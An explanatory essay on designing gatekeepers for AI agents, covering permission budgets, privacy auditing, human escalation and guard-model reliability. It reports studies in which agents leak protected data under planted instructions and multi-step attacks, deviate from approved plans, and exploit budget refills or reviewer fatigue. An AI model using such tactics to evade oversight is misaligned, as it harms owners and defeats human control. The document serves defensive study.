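A requester that isn't in a hurry can wait for more budget. In the simulated attack, the agent ran out because it kept all eight repositories open. Reading one private repository uses about 3 units a minute before the surcharge, and the budget refills at 5 units a minute. Suppose the agent opened a new repository every ten minutes and gave up access after one minute. Even with the surcharge, each repository would use at most about 6 units, while the budget would regain up to 50 between requests. The agent could read all 48 private repositories in under eight hours with its budget almost full the whole time.

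Returning permissions quickly also helps an agent in a hurry. If it opened a new repository every minute and returned its permission for the previous one, it could read about 40 repositories instead of eight before it had to ask the owner. The formula counts the time an agent holds a permission against its budget, but an agent that has copied a file no longer needs the permission.

The ceiling would still stop the agent from publishing the code in that session. To limit the reading itself, the owner could add a second budget that never refills and counts how many private repositories the agent has ever opened. A refill, like any other reset, suits only harms that fade or that the owner can repair. If the owner uses one, its rate deserves more attention than the budget's maximum, because a refill of 5 units a minute can add 7,200 units a day, 12 times what the budget can hold at once.

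A patient agent can also change the limits themselves. If an agent keeps needing the same extra permission, elastic least privilege proposes adding it to the free baseline if the owner approves. The researchers warn that these additions can each look reasonable but together grant too much authority. RATION could have a similar problem if a firm regularly recalculated its thresholds from recent runs, because an agent that did slightly more each month would raise its own limits. Here too, the owner should compare each change with the original limits as well as with last month's.

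### Arbitrary prices

Nobody can say exactly why writing should use three times as much of the budget as reading. Parkinson and colleagues accept that the absolute weights are arbitrary, but argue that their order need not be, and that the limit on total authority holds for any positive weights. That is true, but the weights still determine how much access the budget allows. If the owner sets the weight for access to customer records ten times too low, the agent can hold ten times as much of that access.

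Cheng and colleagues answer more generally that every access decision is a guess about the future, and that setting how much of the budget each request uses at least makes the guess explicit. The owner can then improve it, for instance by replaying old logs and adjusting these amounts until legitimate tasks rarely run out of budget but simulated attacks do.

The owner can often avoid inventing point values by counting in natural units, such as dollars, customer records or outside recipients. Statistical answers about customers instead need a privacy budget, which measures how much the answers reveal together. Separate budgets also prevent an agent from using less in one area to do more in another. With a single pool of points, an agent that sent no emails all week could use its unused points to read more customer records.

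If the agent can see how much of its budget each request would use, an attacker in control of the agent can use those amounts to find the most sensitive data. Grouping the amounts into a few broad bands would reveal less.

### Harm from one cheap grant

Adding the outside analyst to the shared folder takes one request and a few seconds, so any budget large enough for a day's legitimate work would cover it. The owner could make that request count for more than any budget allows, but this would be the same as setting a ceiling.

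Parkinson and colleagues make the same point about their own system. Its budget limits how much authority an agent holds, not how much harm it can do, and a disclosure can happen in seconds. They recommend that the owner either forbid irreversible actions through the ceiling or require approval for each one.

Money is slightly different because the budget and the harm are measured in the same unit. If the marketing agent has $1,800 and spends it all on one worthless survey, the firm loses $1,800 and no more. The owner can set the budget in advance at the amount the firm could afford to lose in a single payment.

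## How should a gatekeeper ration information when answers can be combined?

A gatekeeper can sometimes recover a payment or withdraw a tool permission, but it can't take back an answer. Answers also add up differently from payments. Five payments of $450 always come to $2,250, but two harmless answers can together imply a fact that neither contains, as the two totals revealed the mayor's spending.

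Suppose a requester asks for the average salary in a team of ten, and the gatekeeper answers $61,000. The requester then asks for the average salary of nine of its members, and the gatekeeper answers $60,000. The ten salaries total $610,000 and the nine total $540,000, so the requester can subtract one from the other, a method called differencing, and learn that the tenth person earns $70,000.

Refusing questions about small groups doesn't stop someone from working out one person's salary, because the gatekeeper may give the total for a group of ten and then for nine of its members, and the difference is the tenth person's salary. Refusing any group made by leaving one person out of an earlier group isn't enough either. If Ana and Ben together earn $130,000, Ben and Cara $120,000, and Ana and Cara $126,000, then Ana earns half of $130,000 + $126,000 − $120,000, which is $68,000.

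### When a refusal gives the answer away

Query auditing means checking whether a set of answers reveals something forbidden. An offline auditor looks for leaks after the answers have been given (Shmatikov, *Query Auditing*, university lecture slides). An online auditor checks each new question against the earlier answers and either answers it or refuses. For totals and averages, it can treat each answer as an equation and test whether the equations together reveal any one person's salary. This test would have stopped both examples above.

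However, a refusal can itself disclose something. Suppose the requester knows that three people earn $180,000 in total and asks for the highest salary. If the answer is $70,000, the requester still doesn't know who earns it. But if the answer is $60,000, all three must earn exactly $60,000. An auditor that looks at the true answer and refuses only when it would reveal someone's salary will refuse only when the answer is $60,000. The requester can therefore infer all three salaries from the refusal.

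*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposes that the auditor decide whether to answer without looking at the true answer. The auditor uses only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the requester already has. The requester could therefore have predicted a refusal, and learns nothing new from it. In the example, the auditor would see that $60,000 is a possible answer and refuse whatever the salaries are. The drawback is that it also refuses when they are $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000, even though the answer would have been harmless.

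Gatekeepers that never handle statistics can make the same mistake. If the marketing agent asks whether a particular customer is under investigation for fraud, a gatekeeper might answer "no" when that is true and refuse otherwise. Anyone who has seen a few of its answers will then read a refusal as "yes", so the gatekeeper has to refuse in both cases.

An auditor also knows only about the answers it gave. If nine members of the team tell each other what they earn, the average for all ten reveals the tenth salary, and the auditor could not have predicted this by checking earlier questions.

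### Adding noise

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, protects people even from an observer who already knows everyone else's records. The gatekeeper adds random noise to each answer, so that no single person's record has much influence on what the requester sees. Let *D* and *D*′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. A method *M* of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible answers,

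Pr(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × Pr(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*).

The smaller ε is, the less the answers depend on any one record.

For a total, the usual method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and is symmetric. The noise's average size should be the most that one person could change the total, divided by ε. If salaries run from zero to $200,000 and ε is 0.1, the noise in the total averages $2 million in size. For the team of ten, whose average salary is $61,000, the error in that average is about $200,000, so the answer is useless. For a company with 10,000 staff, the error in the average is only about $200.

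Differencing no longer works, because each total would be off by about $2 million and the requester is looking for a difference of $70,000. At the market-report firm, the gatekeeper could release fairly accurate sales totals for a region with thousands of customers. For the town with 41 customers, noise large enough to hide the mayor's spending would usually make the total too inaccurate to be useful.

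### What does a total of 1.0 mean?

If a requester asks the same question many times and gets fresh noise each time, it can average the noise away. The gatekeeper therefore needs a budget. Under basic composition, the values of ε for separate answers add up, so ten answers at 0.1 each use 1.0 of the budget. They add because each answer can multiply the ratio in the definition by at most *e*^0.1, and ten such factors multiply to *e*, about 2.72.

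This number limits how much the answers can change an observer's belief about one person. Suppose an observer knows every other salary and wants to know whether the tenth person earns $70,000 or $60,000. Answers with a total ε of 1.0 can multiply or divide the odds by at most 2.72. If the observer starts out 50 per cent sure that the salary is $70,000, it will end up between 27 and 73 per cent sure.

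| Observer's initial belief | Highest belief after a total of 0.1 | After 1.0 | After 3.0 | After 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 17% | 60% |
| 10% | 11% | 23% | 69% | 94% |
| 50% | 52% | 73% | 95% | 99% |

A total of 1.0 leaves real doubt about a person, while a total of 5.0 may leave very little. These are worst cases, and an observer will often learn less.

The limit applies to one person's record. If all four members of a family have records that reveal the same secret, the odds can change by a factor of *e*⁴, or about 55. Differential privacy also doesn't hide general facts. If the figures show that customers in the north buy a lot of garden furniture, an observer learns something about every northern customer, including those who aren't in the database.

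### Questions chosen one at a time

Basic composition is pessimistic when there are many questions, because it assumes that every answer shifts the observer's belief as far as possible in the same direction. In practice, some of the shifts cancel. Advanced composition, which Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved in 2010, takes this into account. After *k* answers at ε each, the total is at most

ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ)) + *k*ε(*e*^ε − 1),

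where δ is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail. If δ is one in a million, 1,000 answers at 0.01 each use about 1.8, compared with 10 under basic composition. For ten answers at 0.1, the formula also gives about 1.8, which is worse than the simple sum of 1.0, so a gatekeeper that expects few questions should just add.

The formula needs *k* and ε in advance, but a requester usually chooses each question after seeing the last answer, and may want a rough figure first and a precise one later. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016), by Rogers and colleagues, describes two tools for this case. An odometer reports how much privacy the answers so far have used, and a filter halts before an answer would exceed a fixed limit. If the limit is 1.0 and earlier answers have used 0.8, a filter blocks a question that would use 0.3, but the requester can ask for a noisier answer that would use 0.2.

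With basic composition, this flexibility doesn't loosen the limit, since the filter simply adds up the values of ε. *DDUO* (2021), a paper on tools that track privacy use in programs, points out that the filters and odometers Rogers and colleagues designed for advanced composition give slightly looser limits than the original formula. A filter's refusals disclose nothing, because they depend only on the ε values, which the requester can add up itself.

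Like other budgets for lasting harms, a privacy budget shouldn't refill while the records remain sensitive, and requesters that might combine their answers should share one. But one busy agent can then use up the budget for everyone. The gatekeeper can reduce this problem by storing each noisy answer and giving the same one to anyone who asks the same question. Repeating an answer uses no more of the budget because it reveals nothing new.

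### Secrets made of harmless facts

Governments have had to decide how to handle harmless facts that reveal a secret when combined. In the United States, section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an "additional association or relationship" that meets the usual standard for secrecy and that the items don't reveal individually. The Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, in a chapter covering the law up to November 2022, treats the order as current, and no later order appears to have replaced it.

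The rule has the right form for a gatekeeper because it concerns what the whole collection reveals, but it doesn't specify how large a collection must be before the rule applies. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a critique written under an earlier order, Quist repeats a puzzle about 500 missile silos. The location of one silo is unclassified and the list of all 500 is secret, but it's unclear how to treat a list of 23 or 499. Some official guides classified a "substantially complete" list, and Quist asks whether that means 75 per cent or 99.

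He proposes that if the whole is secret, at least one of the pieces must be secret too. Otherwise an adversary can collect the pieces and assemble the whole. He also argues that because an unclassified item does no damage, any number of them combined do none either. The salary example shows the flaw in this second argument, since either average would be harmless if the other stayed secret. His first proposal is better advice, provided the gatekeeper can choose which piece to withhold after seeing what the requester already has.

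In a case before American courts in 1982, a reporter had asked for readiness ratings for all 168 of the Army's major combat units. Under Army regulations, a single unit's ratings were unclassified, but the Army refused to release the full set. The trial court ordered it to, partly because different people could have asked for the ratings one unit at a time. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt very early. An appeal court reversed the decision. Immediately after first refusing the reporter, the Army had changed its regulation to classify each unit's ratings as well, and Quist suspects that this was one influence on the reversal.

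The rule's vagueness also makes it easy to abuse. The Federation of American Scientists considers classification by compilation more subjective than ordinary classification and open to misuse. *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), by the legal scholar David Pozen, traces how US agencies used the argument more aggressively after the September 2001 attacks. Pozen thought the idea was essentially sound but that agencies applied it in ways nobody could disprove, since almost any fact might be part of some mosaic. An AI gatekeeper could refuse almost anything on the same grounds. It should therefore have to record which earlier answers led to a refusal and what someone could infer by combining them with the new one, so that the owner can check the reasoning.

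### Answers in free text

Most agents answer in sentences, and nobody has a simple way to add noise to a sentence. For example, to answer a yes-or-no question with an ε of 1.0, the gatekeeper would have to tell the truth 73 per cent of the time and lie otherwise. At 0.1, it would tell the truth only 52 per cent of the time. Such answers are useful in a survey of thousands of people, where the lies average out, but not to a colleague who wants to know whether the analyst has signed his confidentiality agreement.

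Disclosure is also harder to define in conversation than in a table of salaries, where the owner can decide that each person's salary is the secret. The same fact may be proper to share in one setting and a breach in another. For example, an employee's illness is a normal subject for the personnel department but not for the outside analyst. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the conditions under which it is shared.

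*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a general measure of leakage for agents that work in a chain, each using the previous one's output. It defines the leak as the amount of information about all the agents' private data that someone could infer from the final output. This covers indirect leaks, where no agent states a secret outright. But to calculate the leak from one email, a gatekeeper would need to know how likely every possible email was under every possible version of the private data.

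A cruder but often practical method is for the gatekeeper to count how many people fit everything it has told a requester about an unnamed person. Suppose it has said that the customer who complained lives in the town with 41 customers, and the requester now asks whether that customer is over 60. If three of the 41 are, "yes" leaves three candidates and "no" leaves 38. If the owner wants at least five candidates to remain, the gatekeeper should refuse to answer even when the answer is "no", because refusing only when the answer is "yes" would reveal it. The refusal still shows that one of the age groups is small, but not which group the customer is in. The count fails if the requester has other sources, such as a neighbour who heard about the complaint.

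The gatekeeper can send questions about numbers to a separate tool that adds noise and keeps its own privacy budget. The language model should see only the noisy result, so that it can't reveal the exact figure later in the conversation.

### Secrets spread over several agents

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether language models can notice when harmless answers combine. They gave each of several defending agents one table. In one example, the first agent's table matched customer numbers to names, the second's matched them to purchases of medical products, and the third's contained insurance claims. Someone who gets answers from all three can learn that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and can infer that he is probably worried about his heart.

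The attacker, an agent running on the openly downloadable model Qwen3-32B, asked one question at a time. Each of the 119 scenarios had a sensitive version and a harmless version, both of which required combining answers. The table gives the share of sensitive inferences the attacker failed to make, followed by the share of harmless requests that succeeded.

| What the defenders did | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
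|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned step by step about their own table | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| Also had a list of sensitive combinations and the earlier questions | 30% / 64% | 39% / 74% | 92% / 64% |
| Also estimated what the requester knew and wanted | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
| Pooled their records and voted, with any one able to block | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

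In the first row, Qwen's two figures add up to 100, and so do Gemini's. This means the requester got what it wanted equally often whether or not the result was sensitive, so the apparent blocks may be ordinary failures to complete the task. Giving these two models a list of sensitive combinations and a history hardly helped. GPT-5 blocked far more with the same information and still completed as many harmless requests. A record of earlier answers seems useful only to a gatekeeper that can work out what those answers imply.

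Asking the two weaker models to think about the requester's aims made them suspicious of honest requests too. Pooling the records gave a better balance, which supports keeping one record for all of an owner's gatekeepers, but the best system still got both versions of a scenario right only 62 per cent of the time. Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan for each scenario, so a real attacker might do worse, and stronger models have appeared since.

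### Secrets carried between groups

In *CoSec*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested agents that keep their memory and files over many sessions. Each agent represented one user in several groups, such as a health support community and a workplace. While working in one group, the agent could still access what it had learned in another, but it wasn't always allowed to share that information.

The researchers wrote 208 scenarios, each combining a legitimate task with an attempt to get protected information. The groups stayed the same in 112 scenarios and changed beforehand in the other 96, for instance when a member left or two groups merged. The researchers ran 13 combinations of a model and the software that operates it, and checked messages, files and tool calls for leaks.

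The agents disclosed protected information in 29 per cent of trials with the best combination of model and software, and in 96 per cent with the worst. Twelve of the 13 combinations still completed more than 85 per cent of the legitimate tasks, so an owner who looked only at finished work would have noticed little wrong. The software mattered as well as the model, since GPT-5.6 Sol leaked in 41 per cent of trials when it ran in Codex and 55 per cent when it ran in another program, Hermes.

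Attacks that combined several plausible steps worked best, with an average success rate of 70 per cent, compared with 58 to 62 per cent for the other kinds. In Hermes, GPT-5.6 Sol leaked in only 10 per cent of trials with planted instructions but in 85 per cent of those with combined steps. A test of prompt injection alone would have made it look fairly safe. All these rates come from scenarios designed to cause leaks, so they don't show how often agents leak in everyday use.

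Chen and colleagues also tried telling agents at the start to respect the groups' boundaries. With the model DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, this reduced leaks from 83 to 59 per cent in one program but left them at 96 per cent in Hermes. Some agents refused to share a file but repeated protected details while explaining why. Others refused at first but gave in when the requester asked again. A gatekeeper can avoid the first mistake by using a fixed refusal message with no details in it. The second mistake is another reason to keep refusals in the shared record.

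## When should a person decide, and what should that person be shown?

When a gatekeeper's rules and records don't settle a request, it can escalate, which means passing the decision to a responsible person. Recent evidence suggests that people stop few of the bad requests they see, but many systems escalate almost everything and rely on people to catch them.

### One planted command

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people review Claude Code's commands before they run. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, but it never ran.

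Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, stopped the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Testers approved 800 of the commands it blocked and stopped six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the check alone.

Testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Habit or fatigue probably explains the decline, but it doesn't explain why testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start. Showing people fewer prompts would therefore solve only part of the problem.

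Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making automated review the default. The testers also had no work of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than real users. Each planted command was dangerous on its own, so the test didn't measure how well people notice small requests that add up to harm. People would probably do worse at that, because they would also have to remember what they had already approved.

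Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with automated review. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences between the users may explain some of the gap.

### Approval as a habit

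In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic earlier reported 93 per cent. Most prompts are for safe commands, so a high approval rate is not necessarily a fault.

Standing rules are more worrying because they remove the prompt. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allow any command, and another 43 per cent allow any command that starts with a program such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. (The report doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules.) A rule like this takes seconds to write and sets no limit on what the allowed commands can add up to. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

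Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found similar habits. In the survey, 64 per cent of respondents said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review, and 21 per cent said they often did so for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

People who were careful about an agent's code were not much more careful about its actions. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Awareness of the risks didn't seem to help either, since 70 per cent of developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents did so, compared with 43 per cent of those who didn't. Only 20 per cent of all respondents logged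 or audited what their agents did, so few had a routine that would show how those actions added up.

These are people's own accounts of their habits, and a quick approval can be sensible if the action is familiar and low-risk.

### Are people better at judging plans?

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before it starts work. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of single prompts. This may be because people judge better when they see all the steps together. A marketing agent's plan to buy five surveys would show their total cost, which none of the separate payment requests would.

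The contrast is weak evidence for this, because a rejection rate doesn't show whether people reject the right plans. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they used planning mainly to agree with the agent on the design and on what they wanted. People often reject a plan to get a better draft, whereas rejecting a single command delays work already under way.

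Approval rates for plans also vary between systems. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) cite a system whose engineers approved 82 per cent of its plans. Five of the ten practitioners they interviewed had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said repeated confirmations had trained them to keep pressing Enter.

A better test would hide the same forbidden combination in a plan for some people and in a series of separate prompts for others, then compare how many in each group noticed it. Even if more people noticed it in the plan, approving a plan would protect the owner only if the agent followed it. Felder and colleagues cite research showing that coding agents often deviate from their plans, yet several developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. A gatekeeper should therefore compare each later request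 with the approved plan.

### Showing the combined effect

Hossain and colleagues tested what a single prompt needs to contain. They gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions (960 in total), half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. The fourth screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the combined effect of the agent's actions.

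| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The action's exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

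Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of arranging it as a ledger is less certain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the arrangement may have made no difference.

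When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. The shared folder is one such case. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and a diagram or a step-by-step account might work better.

The fuller screens also led people to refuse more legitimate requests. Suppose only ten of 1,000 requests are unsafe and the rates in the table still apply. With the short description, people would approve between five and six unsafe requests and refuse about 83 legitimate ones. With the ledger, they would approve two or three unsafe requests but refuse about 140 legitimate ones. At the median times, they would also spend about nine hours reviewing instead of four and a half. Showing people the ledger for every request would therefore block many more legitimate requests and add considerable review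 time for each harmful action it prevented.

The true rates would probably differ when violations are rare, because people who see almost only safe requests get used to approving them. A session of 12 decisions was also too short to show much fatigue.

### When to escalate

If an owner is unsure about a rule, telling the gatekeeper to ask every time can be less cautious than it seems, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

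People who had to decide on every action blocked about 60 per cent of the seven. People blocked 54 per cent when a model approved some actions and passed the rest to them. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories, such as spending money, and blocked only about 40 per cent.

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in that group, participants had approved 133 when asked. For private information, "never" would have blocked every unrequested action and no necessary one, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". These results show that how well an "ask" rule protects the owner depends on the person who answers. They don't explain why participants approved so much, and the difference from the second group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

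A ceiling should therefore be a "never" rule. The gatekeeper should refuse a fifth $450 payment to the survey supplier instead of offering a button to approve it. The owner should decide separately whether to raise the $2,000 limit.

The gatekeeper should escalate before the fifth request. After three payments, the supplier has received $1,350, and a fourth would leave $200, too little for another survey. That is a good time to tell the owner that the report may need more surveys, because there is still time to verify the supplier. If the gatekeeper waits for the fifth request, someone may have to decide on the day the report is due.

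The gatekeeper should also escalate when it lacks evidence. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, when part of the event record was missing, blocking every uncertain action stopped many harmless tasks. They suggest sending such cases to a person, with a clear statement of what is missing. If the gatekeeper can't tell where a chart in the shared folder came from, it should ask someone who can open the chart or find its author, because a person with no more information than the gatekeeper can only guess.

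A third reason to involve a person is that an action is irreversible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a pattern common to several agent platforms, in which an agent must be able to pause before a consequential action, give a person structured information, and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. Nearly every email is irreversible, so the owner needs a narrower rule than escalating every irreversible action. For example, the gatekeeper might escalate the first message to a new outside recipient, or any message with a file derived from customer records.

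If the agent can redo the work, the owner can time checks to save effort. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated when to ask people to check an agent's progress during a long task. Checks along the way cut task completion time by 13.54 per cent compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of 48 participants preferred them. The method assumes that a person who finds a mistake can correct it and have the agent repeat the later steps. Repeating a step can't undo sending customer records to an outsider, so the gatekeeper has to place a check before that step, even if a different schedule would be faster.

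A run of refusals can be another reason to involve a person. Claude Code returns to manual approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This involves a person when something may be wrong, but it also brings back the one-at-a-time prompts that Anthropic's testers did badly at reviewing. Showing the blocked actions together would probably help the person more.

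### What should the screen contain?

Hossain and colleagues based the ledger on four principles: repeat the user's original instructions, show the exact action, state the combined effect, and let the reviewer check every claim. A screen for the request to add the outside analyst to the shared folder might contain the following.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The owner's restriction, word for word | "Do not send customer records outside the firm." |
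| The exact action | Let the analyst, at this email address, open every file in "Market report drafts" |
| The combined effect | The analyst will be able to open a draft that the agent wrote after reading customer records |
| The evidence | Links to the log entries for reading the records and saving the draft, and a note that the source of one chart is unknown |

The owner's exact words matter because a paraphrase such as "protect customer data" might seem to permit a draft with the names removed. The approval should cover only the action on the screen. If the agent then changes the email address or adds a file, the gatekeeper should check again.

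The screen should also show whether the action can be undone. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Let the Agent Do It?*, after interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying another 115. They also suggest letting people say whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. If the owner objects only to letting the analyst into this folder, the agent might reasonably offer to put a clean copy of the draft in another one, but that offer would waste time if the owner doesn't want outsiders to see any drafts.

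The gatekeeper should use its own records to describe the combined effect, because the requester may be mistaken or under an attacker's control. In the invoice example, an agent that had followed planted instructions could describe report.csv as "summary totals for the auditor", and a reviewer who relied on that description would approve the file. The Singapore Consensus warns of attacks that present harmless-looking summaries to people who already trust automated systems too much. The requester can still give its reason, if the screen labels it as the requester's claim.

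The gatekeeper can sometimes find out what an action does by trying it. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs each command in a sandbox, gives a separate approver a report of what changed, and then keeps or reverses the changes. A trial run reveals harm hidden inside a program with a harmless-sounding name, but it can't show what an analyst would do with a customer's details.

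A gatekeeper's summary can also be wrong, and a confidently worded error may mislead people more than a disorganised log would, so the ledger links its claims to the evidence and shows gaps in the record. Hossain and colleagues didn't test whether reviewers would notice a false summary, and they recommend testing this next.

### One decision about several requests

The gatekeeper should group related requests so that the person can see their total. If the marketing agent requests five surveys at $450 each, one question about the $2,250 total is more informative than five separate questions, and it interrupts the person only once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all of its changes together. For irreversible actions, the gatekeeper has to collect the requests before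 any takes effect.

The gatekeeper should group requests by what the owner's rule protects, as it does when it keeps totals. A batch of every request from Tuesday morning might be just as long without showing a useful total.

One bad request can also go unnoticed in a large batch. The person should be able to approve four surveys and refuse the fifth, or approve a whole folder except for one file. The screen should start with the items that bring the total closest to a ceiling.

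Several approvals in a row don't show that the person wants a standing rule. Yan suggests using repeated approvals to propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient. But Salerno and colleagues warn that people may keep approving because they are tired. Any rule the gatekeeper proposes should include an end date and a limit on the total, so that one careless confirmation can't grant unlimited authority.

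### Does escalation merely move the fatigue?

A gatekeeper that escalates every difficult request may exhaust the person reviewing them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and warns that it can set in unnoticed, long before anything visibly fails. An attacker can also cause it by sending many harmless requests before the harmful one.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. If an attacker sends 50 routine requests before a harmful one, and the gatekeeper escalates 88 per cent of the routine requests, the reviewer sees 44 of them first and approves the harmful one about 40 per cent of the time. If the gatekeeper escalates only 26 per cent,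 the reviewer sees 13 first and stops the attack.

Turan also found that escalating everything was not the safest policy. With the same reviewer and 125 difficult actions, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through when the gatekeeper escalated all 125, compared with 42 per cent when it escalated 64 per cent of the actions. These figures follow from the assumed rate of fatigue and don't measure real people. Assuming that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes is especially generous, given that Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the start.

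The objection is therefore right about a gatekeeper that sends most requests to a person. It is much weaker if the gatekeeper settles routine requests itself, refuses any that would exceed a ceiling, and groups the rest for a person. In the snapshot from OpenAI's coding agent, the automated reviewer checked 720 actions and denied seven. A person who had to consider only those seven could spend several minutes on each.

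The owner should also decide in advance what happens when there are too many questions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes limiting the rate of escalation, so that a flood of requests would reduce what the agent may do or bring in a second approver. An attacker would then gain nothing by flooding the reviewer, but an honest agent with many requests would also lose some freedom. Under any limit, an unanswered request should remain ungranted.

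Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who approves an action should not benefit from it, so the head of marketing is a poor choice to decide whether the analyst may see the drafts. They also recommend giving reviewers breaks, rotating them between tasks, and adding a second reviewer for consequential actions.

The owner can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting requests they should refuse, much as Anthropic did in its study. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed ones as a signal that a reviewer needs a break or more training, but warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse. The results can also help the owner decide how many questions to ask. If a reviewer catches 90% of the planted requests in the first ten questions of the day but only half of those after the thirtieth, the gatekeeper should stop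 asking that person well before question 30.

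## How well do AI gatekeepers judge a series of requests, and how should they be tested?

People stop fewer dangerous commands as a session goes on. In the comparison with 1,053 testers, the share of commands that Anthropic's automated check blocked stayed flat however long the session lasted. But a long series of requests can still mislead an AI gatekeeper, because its earlier approvals are often part of the text it reads before its next decision, and it may treat them as a reason to approve again.

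### One correct approval

This happened in Tian and colleagues' queues. After a guard model correctly approved a request whose restriction someone had lifted, it became more likely to approve a similar request that was still forbidden. The queues covered old files under a legal hold, refunds above an approval limit, and software packages that might still be in use.

All 13 models broke the rule more often after the look-alike. The table shows six of them.

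| Model | Runs without a violation after an ordinary request | After a look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 94.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.0% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 76.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 77.6% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 98.9% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 100% | 99.7% |

Qwen3.5-9B broke the rule once in 192 runs after an ordinary request and 45 times after a look-alike. An owner who tested it without a look-alike in the queue would probably have thought it safe.

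A single approval was enough to cause the effect. Three more look-alikes added little, and the effect persisted when several ordinary requests came in between. A limit on consecutive approvals would therefore not have helped much.

The similarity of the two requests mattered more. In one test, Qwen3.5-4B never approved a forbidden refund of $2,400 when the queue held no similar request. It approved the refund in 14 per cent of runs after correctly approving one of $210, and in 56 per cent after correctly approving one of $2,150. This is a problem for a gatekeeper facing salami tactics, where each request closely resembles the one before.

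The effect also appeared in an existing benchmark of phone company customer service, where the models could reason before acting. Nemotron wrongly lifted a customer's suspension in 18 of 384 runs after making an ordinary change to another line, and in 237 of 384 after correctly lifting a different suspension.

### Why does the guard repeat itself?

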